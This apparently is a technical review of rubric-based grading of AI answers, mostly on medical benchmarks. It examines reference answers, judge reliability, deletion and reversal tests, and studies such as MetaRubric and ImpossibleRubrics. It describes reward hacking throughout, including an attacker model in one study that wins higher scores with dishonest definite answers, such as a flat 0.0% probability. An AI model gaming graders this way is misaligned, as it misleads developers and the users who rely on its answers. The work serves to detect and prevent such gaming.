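References also go out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a judge scored a correct answer at zero because the reference list was outdated. Feng et al. also had annotators look up the facts behind 400 answers to short factual questions. The annotators' findings imply that about 4% of the answers that earlier reference-based labels had marked correct were wrong. Agreement with a reference was therefore good evidence of correctness on these questions, but it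 is much easier to write a reference answer for a trivia question than for a treatment plan. And if a reference states only a conclusion, agreement with it doesn't show whether the policy's reasoning was sound.

### Quality relative to the policy

A correct reference can still be worse than the policy's answer, for instance because it leaves out a warning. HealthBench shows that this can happen even when experts write the reference.

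OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that models generated most of the conversations. GPT-4.1 grades responses against these criteria.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers and scored them on HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes two rounds. In the first, with models from September 2024, physicians improved the models' answers by editing them, but physicians who wrote without a model's help scored lowest, below the models alone. In the second, with models from April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers, and matched or exceeded them on accuracy, completeness, communication, context and instruction-following.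 On the whole benchmark, GPT-4o had scored 0.32 in August 2024, and o3 reached 0.60.

HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". This claim is fairly narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

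Using these scores to decide which answers are better has a further problem, because a rubric and a judge produced them, and the reference comparison is meant to test whether rubrics and judges can be trusted. HealthBench's criteria mostly reward content, which puts brief answers at a disadvantage. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of these criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and 70% of those described something the answer should contain. The same paper measured GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians' verdicts at a macro-F1 of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which is roughly as good as a physician grader. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes, but physicians disagree with one another quite often.

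*Rubricon* treats HealthBench's physician answers as examples rather than gold references, because the answers score poorly under HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. Either the physicians wrote weak answers or the rubrics require more than a good doctor would write, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Human raters can compare answers without relying on a rubric score from GPT-4.1. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with answers from several generations of models. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and referrals. However, OpenAI was still testing its own product.

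*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes evidence from outside the company. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases and blinded experts scored the results. The median score was 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The interval around the difference is wide, from 2 to 30 percentage points, but GPT-4 is now a very old model.

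Newer models have also taken a harder test. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations, as *MDIA* (2026) recounts. In about a third of them, physicians were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The physicians who wrote answers again had unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

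| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that the physicians' answers could serve as references for a policy at the level of Grok 4.20, but not for GPT-5.4. On the original HealthBench, the physicians' answers may not be good enough even for a small policy. The small policies that Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics scored higher on 1,000 of its questions than GPT-4o did on the full set, though this comparison is rough because the question sets differ.

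The most direct test of the assumption is to have both answers rated by people who don't know who wrote them. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases. Panels of physicians rated the answers in 11 domains, including safety and suitability to the local context.

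### After the policy overtakes the reference

Once the policy's answers are usually better than the references, a positive score gap is no longer a warning sign in general, but it can still be one on individual questions where the reference is better. Suppose GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians in true quality averages 4.4 points and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25. If the differences are roughly normal, the physician's answer is still better on about 43% of questions, or about 225 of the 525. A blinded panel can identify those questions, and the misordering argument still applies to them. Ratings are noisy, so a second panel should confirm the selection. Otherwise it will include many references that the first panel rated higher only by chance.

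A reference answer may be right about a particular point even if it is worse overall than the policy's answer. If the reference gives the correct dose and the policy gives a different one, the policy's dose is wrong however well it explains the rest. Developers can check whether the grader gave credit for the wrong dose without deciding which answer is better overall.

Experts can produce stronger references by editing the policy's own answers. An editor who corrects a mistake and changes nothing else produces a reference at least as good as the original and very similar in length and form. If the grader ranks the original higher, its ranking is wrong. HealthBench's first round suggests that physicians could improve model answers this way in 2024.

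Expert involvement doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which the median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for the model alone. The physicians were using the model as an aid rather than correcting a finished answer, but a developer should still have someone compare the edited answer with the original. Anything that both the policy and the editor overlook will be missing from both answers, so the comparison won't expose it.

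If the policy's answer is known to be better than the reference, a grader that scores the reference higher is also wrong. This comparison finds graders that underrate good answers, but it doesn't detect specification gaming, which requires an overrated answer.

### Completeness

The policy may write a good answer that differs from the reference. A developer who treats credit for any point missing from the reference as false will penalise true and useful statements.

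Feng and colleagues measured this kind of error on short factual questions. A judge that compared 624 answers with lists of reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. Exact text matching, a cruder method, accepted none of 26 wrong answers in a pilot sample but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones, some because they were paraphrased. So disagreement with a reference is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than agreement is that it is right. In the sample that the annotators fact-checked, about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels had marked wrong were factually correct.

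The grader FactForm accepts answers that match the reference, and when there is no match it checks the answer against a short factual note from Wikipedia. The search for the note uses only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence the evidence. On new questions, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1 under FactForm and 0.20 under a yes-or-no judge that had only the references to check against. But wrong answers also received more credit under FactForm, 0.07 instead of 0.03. This is a drawback for preventing gaming, since a policy can learn to exploit whatever credit wrong answers receive.

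An incomplete reference can fail to help at all with longer texts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in machine-written news summaries and in answers to questions, and varied what else the judge saw. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of correct items it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

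| What else the judge saw | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or source | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On summaries, giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the source article undid most of the article's benefit. With the reference, the judge flagged too many correct sentences: 70% when it also had the article and 85% when it didn't, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

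The two tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. Suppose an article reports that a storm killed three people, cut power to 200 homes and closed the schools. A reference summary might mention the deaths and the power cut, while the policy's summary mentions the deaths and the schools. Both are accurate, but a judge that has only the reference flags the sentence about schools as unsupported. If the question is instead how many people died, any number other than three is wrong. A difference from the reference shows an error only when the reference and its paraphrases are the only acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues give the same explanation.

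The question-answering result is slightly inflated because a correct answer in that data largely repeats the reference, so it is easy to approve. Kumar and colleagues consider the share of false answers caught a fairer measure, and by that measure the reference did only slightly better than the source (88% to 85%). They used one judge and one dataset for each task, and the question-answering run was exploratory, though repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

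Most questions with rubrics combine both situations. The bicarbonate patient has one safe dose range, but there are many good ways to explain it and several warnings worth adding. A policy answer that contradicts the reference on the dose is probably wrong. A warning that the reference doesn't contain isn't evidence of gaming until someone has checked whether it is true and useful.

Several references for the same question cover more of the acceptable answers than one does. In *WHBench*, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's answers. If each expert has an even chance of mentioning some valid point, a single reference misses it half the time, and four references all miss it about 6% of the time. The real figure will be higher, because people with similar training tend to leave out the same things. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a related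 benefit from pooling the content of several research reports into rubrics. When experts compared rubrics on 25 questions, the pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons and human-written rubrics won 28%.

### Whether the judge applies the reference

When a developer shows the reference to the judge, the judge has to use it. The judge in the news experiment relied on the reference too much, but a judge can also ignore it.

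*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. If the correct reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap might be Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap might be someone with no connection to football. Each question had one answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false one, and each judge graded both answers against both references. The judges were told to grade against the reference they were given, so they should have accepted the answers that matched it and rejected the others.

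The losses were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half of the answers match the false reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so even if it rejected every matching answer, it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference, presumably because it relied on its own knowledge of the correct answers.

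The judges understood the task, since the loss almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. The loss was larger when the person swapped in was famous rather than obscure, and when the question was about a permanent fact rather than a changing one. These results suggest that judges override a reference when they hold a firm belief about the answer.

Changing the instructions only partly helped. With GPT-4o, a more forceful instruction reduced the loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss for plausible swaps.

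Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. Larger size didn't solve it in their tests, but newer kinds of model did better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Training runs often use cheaper judges, such as GPT-4o-mini in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues, so developers should try the swap test on the judge they will use.

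The habit that leads a judge to ignore a false reference also leads it to ignore a true one that contradicts its own errors, and the reference matters most on those questions. When there is no such conflict, judges can follow references closely. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and removing parts of the rubric showed that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect.

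### Independence from the rubric and the grader

Developers often write the rubric from the same reference that they would like to test it with. The comparison then can't fail. If every criterion restates something in the reference, the reference meets them all, so $c_j^{\text{ref}} = 1$ for every $j$ and its score is 1. For any policy answer,

$$R(\text{pol}) - R(\text{ref}) = R(\text{pol}) - 1 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_j^{\text{pol}} - c_j^{\text{ref}} \le 0$$

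If the reference answer earns every criterion, the policy cannot outscore it, either overall or on any single criterion. A policy that earns every criterion through false credit also scores 1, so the gap is zero and the developer may conclude that the policy has reached expert quality.

Mistakes in the reference go unnoticed for the same reason. If the reference gives a wrong dose, a rubric based on it will reward that dose, and a policy that gives the right dose will lose points. The reference's high score is therefore not independent evidence that it is correct.

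Some rubrics, like the bicarbonate one, also require things that their reference answer lacks. The comparison then tests only those additions, not anything taken from the reference.

A better procedure is to write the rubric from one expert's answer and test it with answers from others. Suppose answers from two other good experts score 0.62 and 0.58. A good answer that wasn't used to write the rubric then earns about 0.6, so a policy that scores 0.9 deserves a closer look, even though it is below the original reference's 1.0. With data like that of *WHBench*, which has several independent answers per question, each expert's answer could be tested against a rubric written from another's. *Health-SCORE* similarly uses its own rubrics to train and guide models, then measures the results with rubrics that human experts wrote for HealthBench and a second benchmark.

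References can also share errors with the judge, most obviously when the same model wrote the references. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own mistakes as references, the judge graded against them about as reliably as against true ones, so its verdicts gave no sign that the references were false. To look for shared errors, an expert can check a sample of questions and record where the reference is wrong and where the judge is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 5% of questions and the judge on 10%, both would be wrong on about 0.5% if their errors were independent. If the expert finds that both are wrong on 3%, and in the same way, the errors probably have a common source.

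A possible conflict of interest weakens HealthBench's physician comparison. The references came from physicians, but OpenAI designed the benchmark, and its GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the two models that beat the physicians. *MDIA* warns of conflicts of interest when a benchmark's provider also sells models. Lin found no sign that judges with a rubric favour models from their own family, which is mildly reassuring, but the evidence comes from only 24 exam questions.

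### Length, form and information

The experts in *WHBench* averaged 94 words per answer, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so an honest policy could outscore these references on nearly every question just by writing more. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional uses a length-adjusted score for this reason.

Adjusting for length can remove too much, because short answers are sometimes worse. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. On a five-point scale where 3 meant the right length, they found the physicians' answers a little short (2.4 on average) and the model's a little long (3.4). For completeness, they gave the physicians 3.4 out of 5 and the model 4.5. Patients can't judge medical accuracy, but they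 can tell whether an answer told them enough. Correcting for every effect of length would hide this difference in completeness.

To estimate the role of length, a developer can fit a line across questions:

$$\text{gap}_i = \alpha + \beta\,(L_i^{\text{pol}} - L_i^{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $L$ is the number of words, $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation and $\alpha$ is the expected gap between answers of equal length. If the policy always writes at least 100 words more than the reference, no pair of answers comes near equal length and $\alpha$ is an extrapolation. An experiment is more reliable. An editor expands the reference to the policy's usual length, or gives it the policy's headings and bullet points, without adding any claims. If the score rises, the grader is rewarding length or layout.

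The policy and the writer of the reference answer also need access to the same information. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which includes a search tool for medical literature, and 48.1 outside it. The 10.9-point difference is more than twice the plain model's lead over the physicians, although The Decoder cautions that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical setup. A policy that can search the literature may therefore beat a reference written from memory without gaming the grader.

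The reference writer and the policy may also see different parts of the conversation. *MDIA* notes that 115 of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases contain a second user message that refines the question, so an expert who saw only the first message would have answered a different question. The writer can also know more than the policy, as when a doctor writes the reference with the patient's later test results in mind. The policy can't know those results, so a rubric that requires them rewards guessing. Developers can avoid both problems by recording exactly what each writer saw.

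### Exposure during training

If the policy has seen the reference answer, it may reproduce that answer. The score gap on that question then disappears and the policy passes a hidden check, even though it may still be gaming the grader on questions whose references it doesn't know. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this. OpenAI released HealthBench's data and evaluation code on GitHub, so later models may well have seen them in training.

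To test whether the policy saw a reference during training, developers can give it the question and the first half of the reference, then measure how much of the second half it reproduces word for word. References that experts wrote after the policy's training data ends provide a baseline, since the policy can match those only by chance or through stock phrases. This test misses a policy that learned the content but not the wording, so developers can also commission new questions of similar difficulty. If the policy scores 0.10 below the references on the new questions but only 0.02 below on the published ones, exposure is a likely explanation.

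A reference can also leak through the reward, even if the policy is never given it. When the rubric comes from the reference, training rewards the policy for each piece of the reference that it includes, so over many updates the policy can learn what the reference contains. Also, each time a developer compares the scores, changes the weights and trains again, the grader fits that set of references a little better, including their quirks.

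The remedy is to hold some references back. With 400 questions, a developer might use 300 to find faults and adjust weights, and keep the other 100 out of training and adjustment until the final run. If the share of misordered pairs falls from 20% to 5% on the 300, but only from 20% to 14% on the 100, most of the apparent improvement was specific to the references the developer had used.

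## Tests on fixed answers with known defects

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by making the comparison answer themselves. They take an answer that meets a criterion, delete the part that meets it, and have the judge grade both versions. Because they removed that part themselves, they know the intact version is better and don't need an expert to confirm it. The two versions also have the same style and layout and are similar in length, so these explain little of any difference in score.

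In the bicarbonate example, a developer could take an answer that explains why the first correction is only partial and delete the explanation. If the judge still marks the criterion for that explanation as met, it has given false credit.

Developers also need control edits, which change the text but leave the criterion met. Without them, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would pass the test. A judge's sensitivity is the share of criterion-breaking edits that change its verdict, and its invariance is the share of control edits that don't. A judge that marks everything as met has an invariance of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

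*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, includes both kinds of edit. It rewrites answers so that they clearly violate the rubric but keep their topic and structure, and it also paraphrases answers or changes only their blank lines and indentation. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures judges' sensitivity and invariance when they assess whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Its edits include widening the population a claim covers and removing a hedge. The judges were far more invariant than sensitive, so a judge can correctly ignore length and layout and still miss a change in what the answer claims.

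### Deleting the required content

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, ran a deletion test on answers from rubric-based training to study what they call vacuous credit, which is credit for information or an action that the answer omits entirely. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

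Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each of 1,000 rollouts that had been judged correct during training. In one copy, it deleted everything the target criterion required and kept the generic statements. In the other, the control, it deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the originals and the copies, using the same instructions as in training. The table shows how many of the awards given to the original answers were still given after each edit.

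| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Sensitivity was therefore 18.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 30.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. The judges also withdrew some awards after the harmless deletion. Compared with that deletion, removing the required content raised the withdrawal rate by only about 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

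Some of the 1,000 answers may never have contained the required content. If 300 of them lacked it from the start, GPT-5.5 had nothing to delete from those answers, and their awards would survive automatically. GPT-4o-mini would then have kept 520 of the other 700 awards, or 74%. The judge would be somewhat better at detecting deletions than the table indicates, but the policy would also have received 300 awards for answers that lacked the required content before any deletion.

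A single false award can make GRPO reinforce a rollout it would otherwise discourage. Suppose four rollouts score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first got 0.4 of its score for content it doesn't contain. The mean is 0.6, so training makes the first rollout more likely. Without the false award, it would score 0.3 against a mean of 0.5, and training would make it less likely. Fan and Yoon found such reversals when they corrected awards in recorded groups of rollouts.

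### Revising the criterion

Fan and Yoon blame both loosely worded criteria and careless judging. If a criterion reads "considers the patient's location" instead of "asks for the patient's location", a remark about regional differences arguably meets it. Lowering the criterion's weight wouldn't help much, because it would also lower the reward for actually asking. So they rewrite such criteria during training.

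At the end of each training stage, a language model reads the original rubric, the current rubric and a recent answer from the policy, and may propose a clearer wording for one criterion. Fan and Yoon keep the new wording only if it raises the judge's agreement with a panel's verdicts by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. Without the second condition, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

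The judge, the panel, the reviewer and the model that proposes the wording are all GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. It helps that the panel never sees the proposed wording, but the panel still can't catch an error that GPT-5.4-mini makes under every set of instructions.

The method also changes the scoring. For each criterion, the judge gives three marks between 0 and 1, and the criterion earns the lowest of them:

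$$\rho_k = \min(\text{satisfaction}_k,\ \text{coverage}_k,\ \text{support}_k)$$

If the required content is missing, coverage is zero, and a generous mark for satisfaction can't make up for it. An answer that states the wrong sample size has coverage but not satisfaction. Each question is also paired with a version in which one relevant fact differs, such as an age of 60 instead of 40, so that a stock answer is less likely to suit both. On most tasks, the policy gets a further reward when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, can answer multiple-choice questions about the case from the policy's answer alone.

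The weights change too, but not in order to penalise suspicious criteria. Fan and Yoon sort criteria into groups, and a group that the policy fails more often than average gains weight while the others lose it:

$$w_k = \omega\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

Here $\omega$ is the starting weight for the criterion's severity, $L_g$ is the group's failure rate and $\bar L$ is the average failure rate. A group whose failure rate is 30 percentage points above average gains about 3% in weight per stage, and no weight may rise by more than 20% in total. If the grading pass that measures failures gives a criterion false credit, the criterion looks mastered and its group wrongly loses some weight.

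Fan and Yoon compared the method with plain GRPO on a fixed rubric and with three newer training algorithms. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of 500 yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts, and the accuracy score on the hardest 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
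| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The headline gain of 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA is relative to plain GRPO. Compared with the best other algorithm, the gain is one to nine questions out of 500. Each configuration ran only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

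The revised rubric didn't work well by itself. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final rubric held fixed, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than plain GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that requirements which help late in training give a different signal at the beginning. In another run, they kept the new scoring but froze the rubric's wording and weights, and the result fell by 3.2 points to about 9.9. Any gain from the method on this test seems to depend on changing the rubric as the policy changes.

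It is unclear how many revisions the method made. Fan and Yoon count 4,727 revised criteria for HealthBench, 45% of the total, but their published settings allow at most one proposal at the end of each stage. Those settings also imply fewer than 1,400 training updates, so even a revision after every update couldn't produce that many. The limit of one proposal may apply to each question instead.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

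A stronger edit than deleting the evidence that an answer meets a criterion is to make the answer violate it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried this stronger edit in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* after finding that a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench fairly well from the text of the criterion, without seeing any answer. This didn't prove that the judge was ignoring the answers, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. To test whether the judge was responding to the answers, they had to vary the answer and keep the criterion fixed.

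They sampled 500 conversations and picked one criterion from each. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged both. The results for the 493 valid pairs follow.

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the satisfying answer meets the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the violating answer meets it | 88 | 17.8% |
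| Both meet it | 107 | 21.7% |
| Neither meets it | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the first row is correct. A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would get 25% of the pairs right, so 37.7% is poor but better than chance. The judge credited 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones, so it was right on about 60% of individual answers.

The 88 reversed pairs may reflect flaws in the answers as well as in the judge. Mistral-7B may not have followed its instructions in some answers, and Bagaria and colleagues, who inspected the pairs by hand, acknowledge that such errors may contribute. The two answers in a pair were also written separately rather than edited from a common text, so they could differ in many other ways. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. The study is a good reason to test a small judge before training with it, but the 37.7% is not a reliable estimate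 for stronger judges.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion, using 1,000 conversations. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of answers from Llama. In nearly all the other cases, the judge marked neither version as met. This may be correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "recommends against antibiotics". Exactly one version must be true only if the reversed criterion reads "does not recommend antibiotics". In 0.8% of the Gemma cases and 3.1% of the Llama cases, the judge marked both versions as met, which is much harder to defend.

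In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu gradually damaged answers on HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, to see how quickly the whole score fell. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as they reversed more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. They often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

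Reversing the meaning of a sentence about a drug dose does more harm than adding a stray sentence about the weather, so it should lower the score faster, though nobody has established how much faster. But if a grader barely lowers the score for filler, training a policy against it will do little to discourage filler. A better judge may not solve this, because if no criterion mentions relevance, a padded answer will keep its score even when the judge is right on every criterion.

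### Changing one criterion and watching the others

An edit aimed at one criterion can also change the verdicts on others. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) use this effect to compare rubrics written by language models with those written by experts. They edit an answer until it passes one rubric, then check whether it has also improved on the other.

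One test used 105 HealthBench questions with answers from GPT-5.6-Terra, and three models wrote a rubric for each question. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in the generated rubric. The measure is the number of expert criteria the edit fixed minus the number it broke, divided by the number the original answer failed. If an answer had failed four expert criteria and the edit fixed one without breaking any others, the result would be 25%.

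The result was 11% with rubrics from Claude Opus 5 and indistinguishable from zero with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a policy might learn to earn full marks under a Qwen rubric and look no better to an expert. Ordinary comparisons between the rubrics did little to reveal this problem. Generated and expert rubrics agreed moderately on how to rank answers from eight models, and the three generators were statistically indistinguishable on that measure.

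Edits in the opposite direction transferred much better to the expert criteria. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. But these edits were much cruder. They cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and removing that much text will make an answer fail many criteria the edits didn't target.

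Edits for a single criterion are a fairer comparison, because they shortened answers by only 8% on average. When an edit made an answer pass a generated criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved in 82% to 87% of cases. When an edit made an answer fail a generated criterion it had passed, no expert criterion got worse in 47% to 57% of cases. The asymmetry therefore remains with smaller edits, although the edits that made answers worse still changed about twice as many words. Skalnes and colleagues suggest that the criteria an answer already meets may be more alike than those it fails. As evidence, they had a language model rate how similar each generated criterion was to its closest expert criterion, from 0 to 9. The average was about 4.5 for criteria that the answers had met and about 3.5 for those they had failed.

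The same edits also reveal criteria that reward the same content twice, as when the stock sentence met both "states its limits" and "recommends a clinician". In the expert rubrics, editing an answer to pass one criterion it had failed also made it pass at least one other in the same rubric 29% of the time. Editing it to fail one criterion it had passed also made it fail at least one other 53% of the time. These results are stronger evidence of overlap than correlations between verdicts, because the model making the edit had seen only one of the criteria.

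Skalnes and colleagues also checked an existing method for producing answers that are meant to be bad, in which a model answers one question while trying to satisfy the rubric for another. Under the expert rubrics, a physician's answer scored higher than a spoiled one only about 60% of the time. For most strong models, spoiling an answer made it fail only 9% to 13% of the expert criteria it had met, so a spoiled answer can still be better than the physician's.

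Developers often label the answers in a test set by the instruction that produced each one, rather than by reading the answer. If a model writes longer answers when asked to satisfy a criterion, length then predicts the labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a published data set in which a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than the judge did. Before trusting such a test, a developer should have someone read a sample of the edited answers without knowing which version is which, and should check whether word counts alone predict the labels.

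### Questions that the evidence can't answer

The honest answer to some questions is known in advance because the available evidence doesn't support the conclusion requested. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 such tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Each has a closed set of documents, a question worded to elicit a definite conclusion, a fixed honest answer, and a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and may not claim.

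The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes the answer that it expects to score highest, regardless of honesty.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the attack and the honest answer from 0 to 100 under the rubric, without being told which is which.
4. An "oracle", again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attack violates the certificate.

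An attack succeeds if it violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks. Attacks succeeded on 8% of the rubrics from Claude Opus 5, 10% to 18% of those from most other models, and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini.

Qin and colleagues also report rates of 36% to 98% on a subset of 45 tasks. They chose these tasks because attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three models' rubrics, so the high rates are partly due to this selection.

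In one recorded case, the question calls for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The honest answer explains that no probability follows from this evidence and scores 36. The attack answers 0.0% and scores 100. This 64-point lead is only one example, and the success rates don't show how large the typical lead is, because even a tie counts as a success.

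Here the judge applied the rubric faithfully. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave 30 of its 100 points for stating one percentage without hedging and another 20 for giving 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong thing if it used criteria like these.

The risk depends heavily on why the question is unanswerable. Qin and colleagues report success rates by type for three of the models, with 25 tasks of each type.

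| Why the question has no honest definite answer | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is insufficient | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Credible sources conflict | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| The list it asks for has no limit | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| No document supports the claim it presupposes | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Other evidence undercuts the apparent support | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Its premise is false | 0% | 0% | 0% |

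These models apparently write sound rubrics when a document plainly contradicts the question. They do much worse when the documents just don't settle it.

The faults also vary between rubrics that the same model writes for the same task. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, attacks succeeded against some but not all of the six on 27 tasks. Testing one rubric therefore doesn't show whether another from the same model is sound. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the attacks' success rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

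Qin and colleagues derived rubrics from the certificates, and these rubrics resisted every attack on the 45 hard tasks. This shows that a rubric that favours honesty is possible for these tasks, though the test is partly circular because the oracle's definition of a violation was based on the same certificates.

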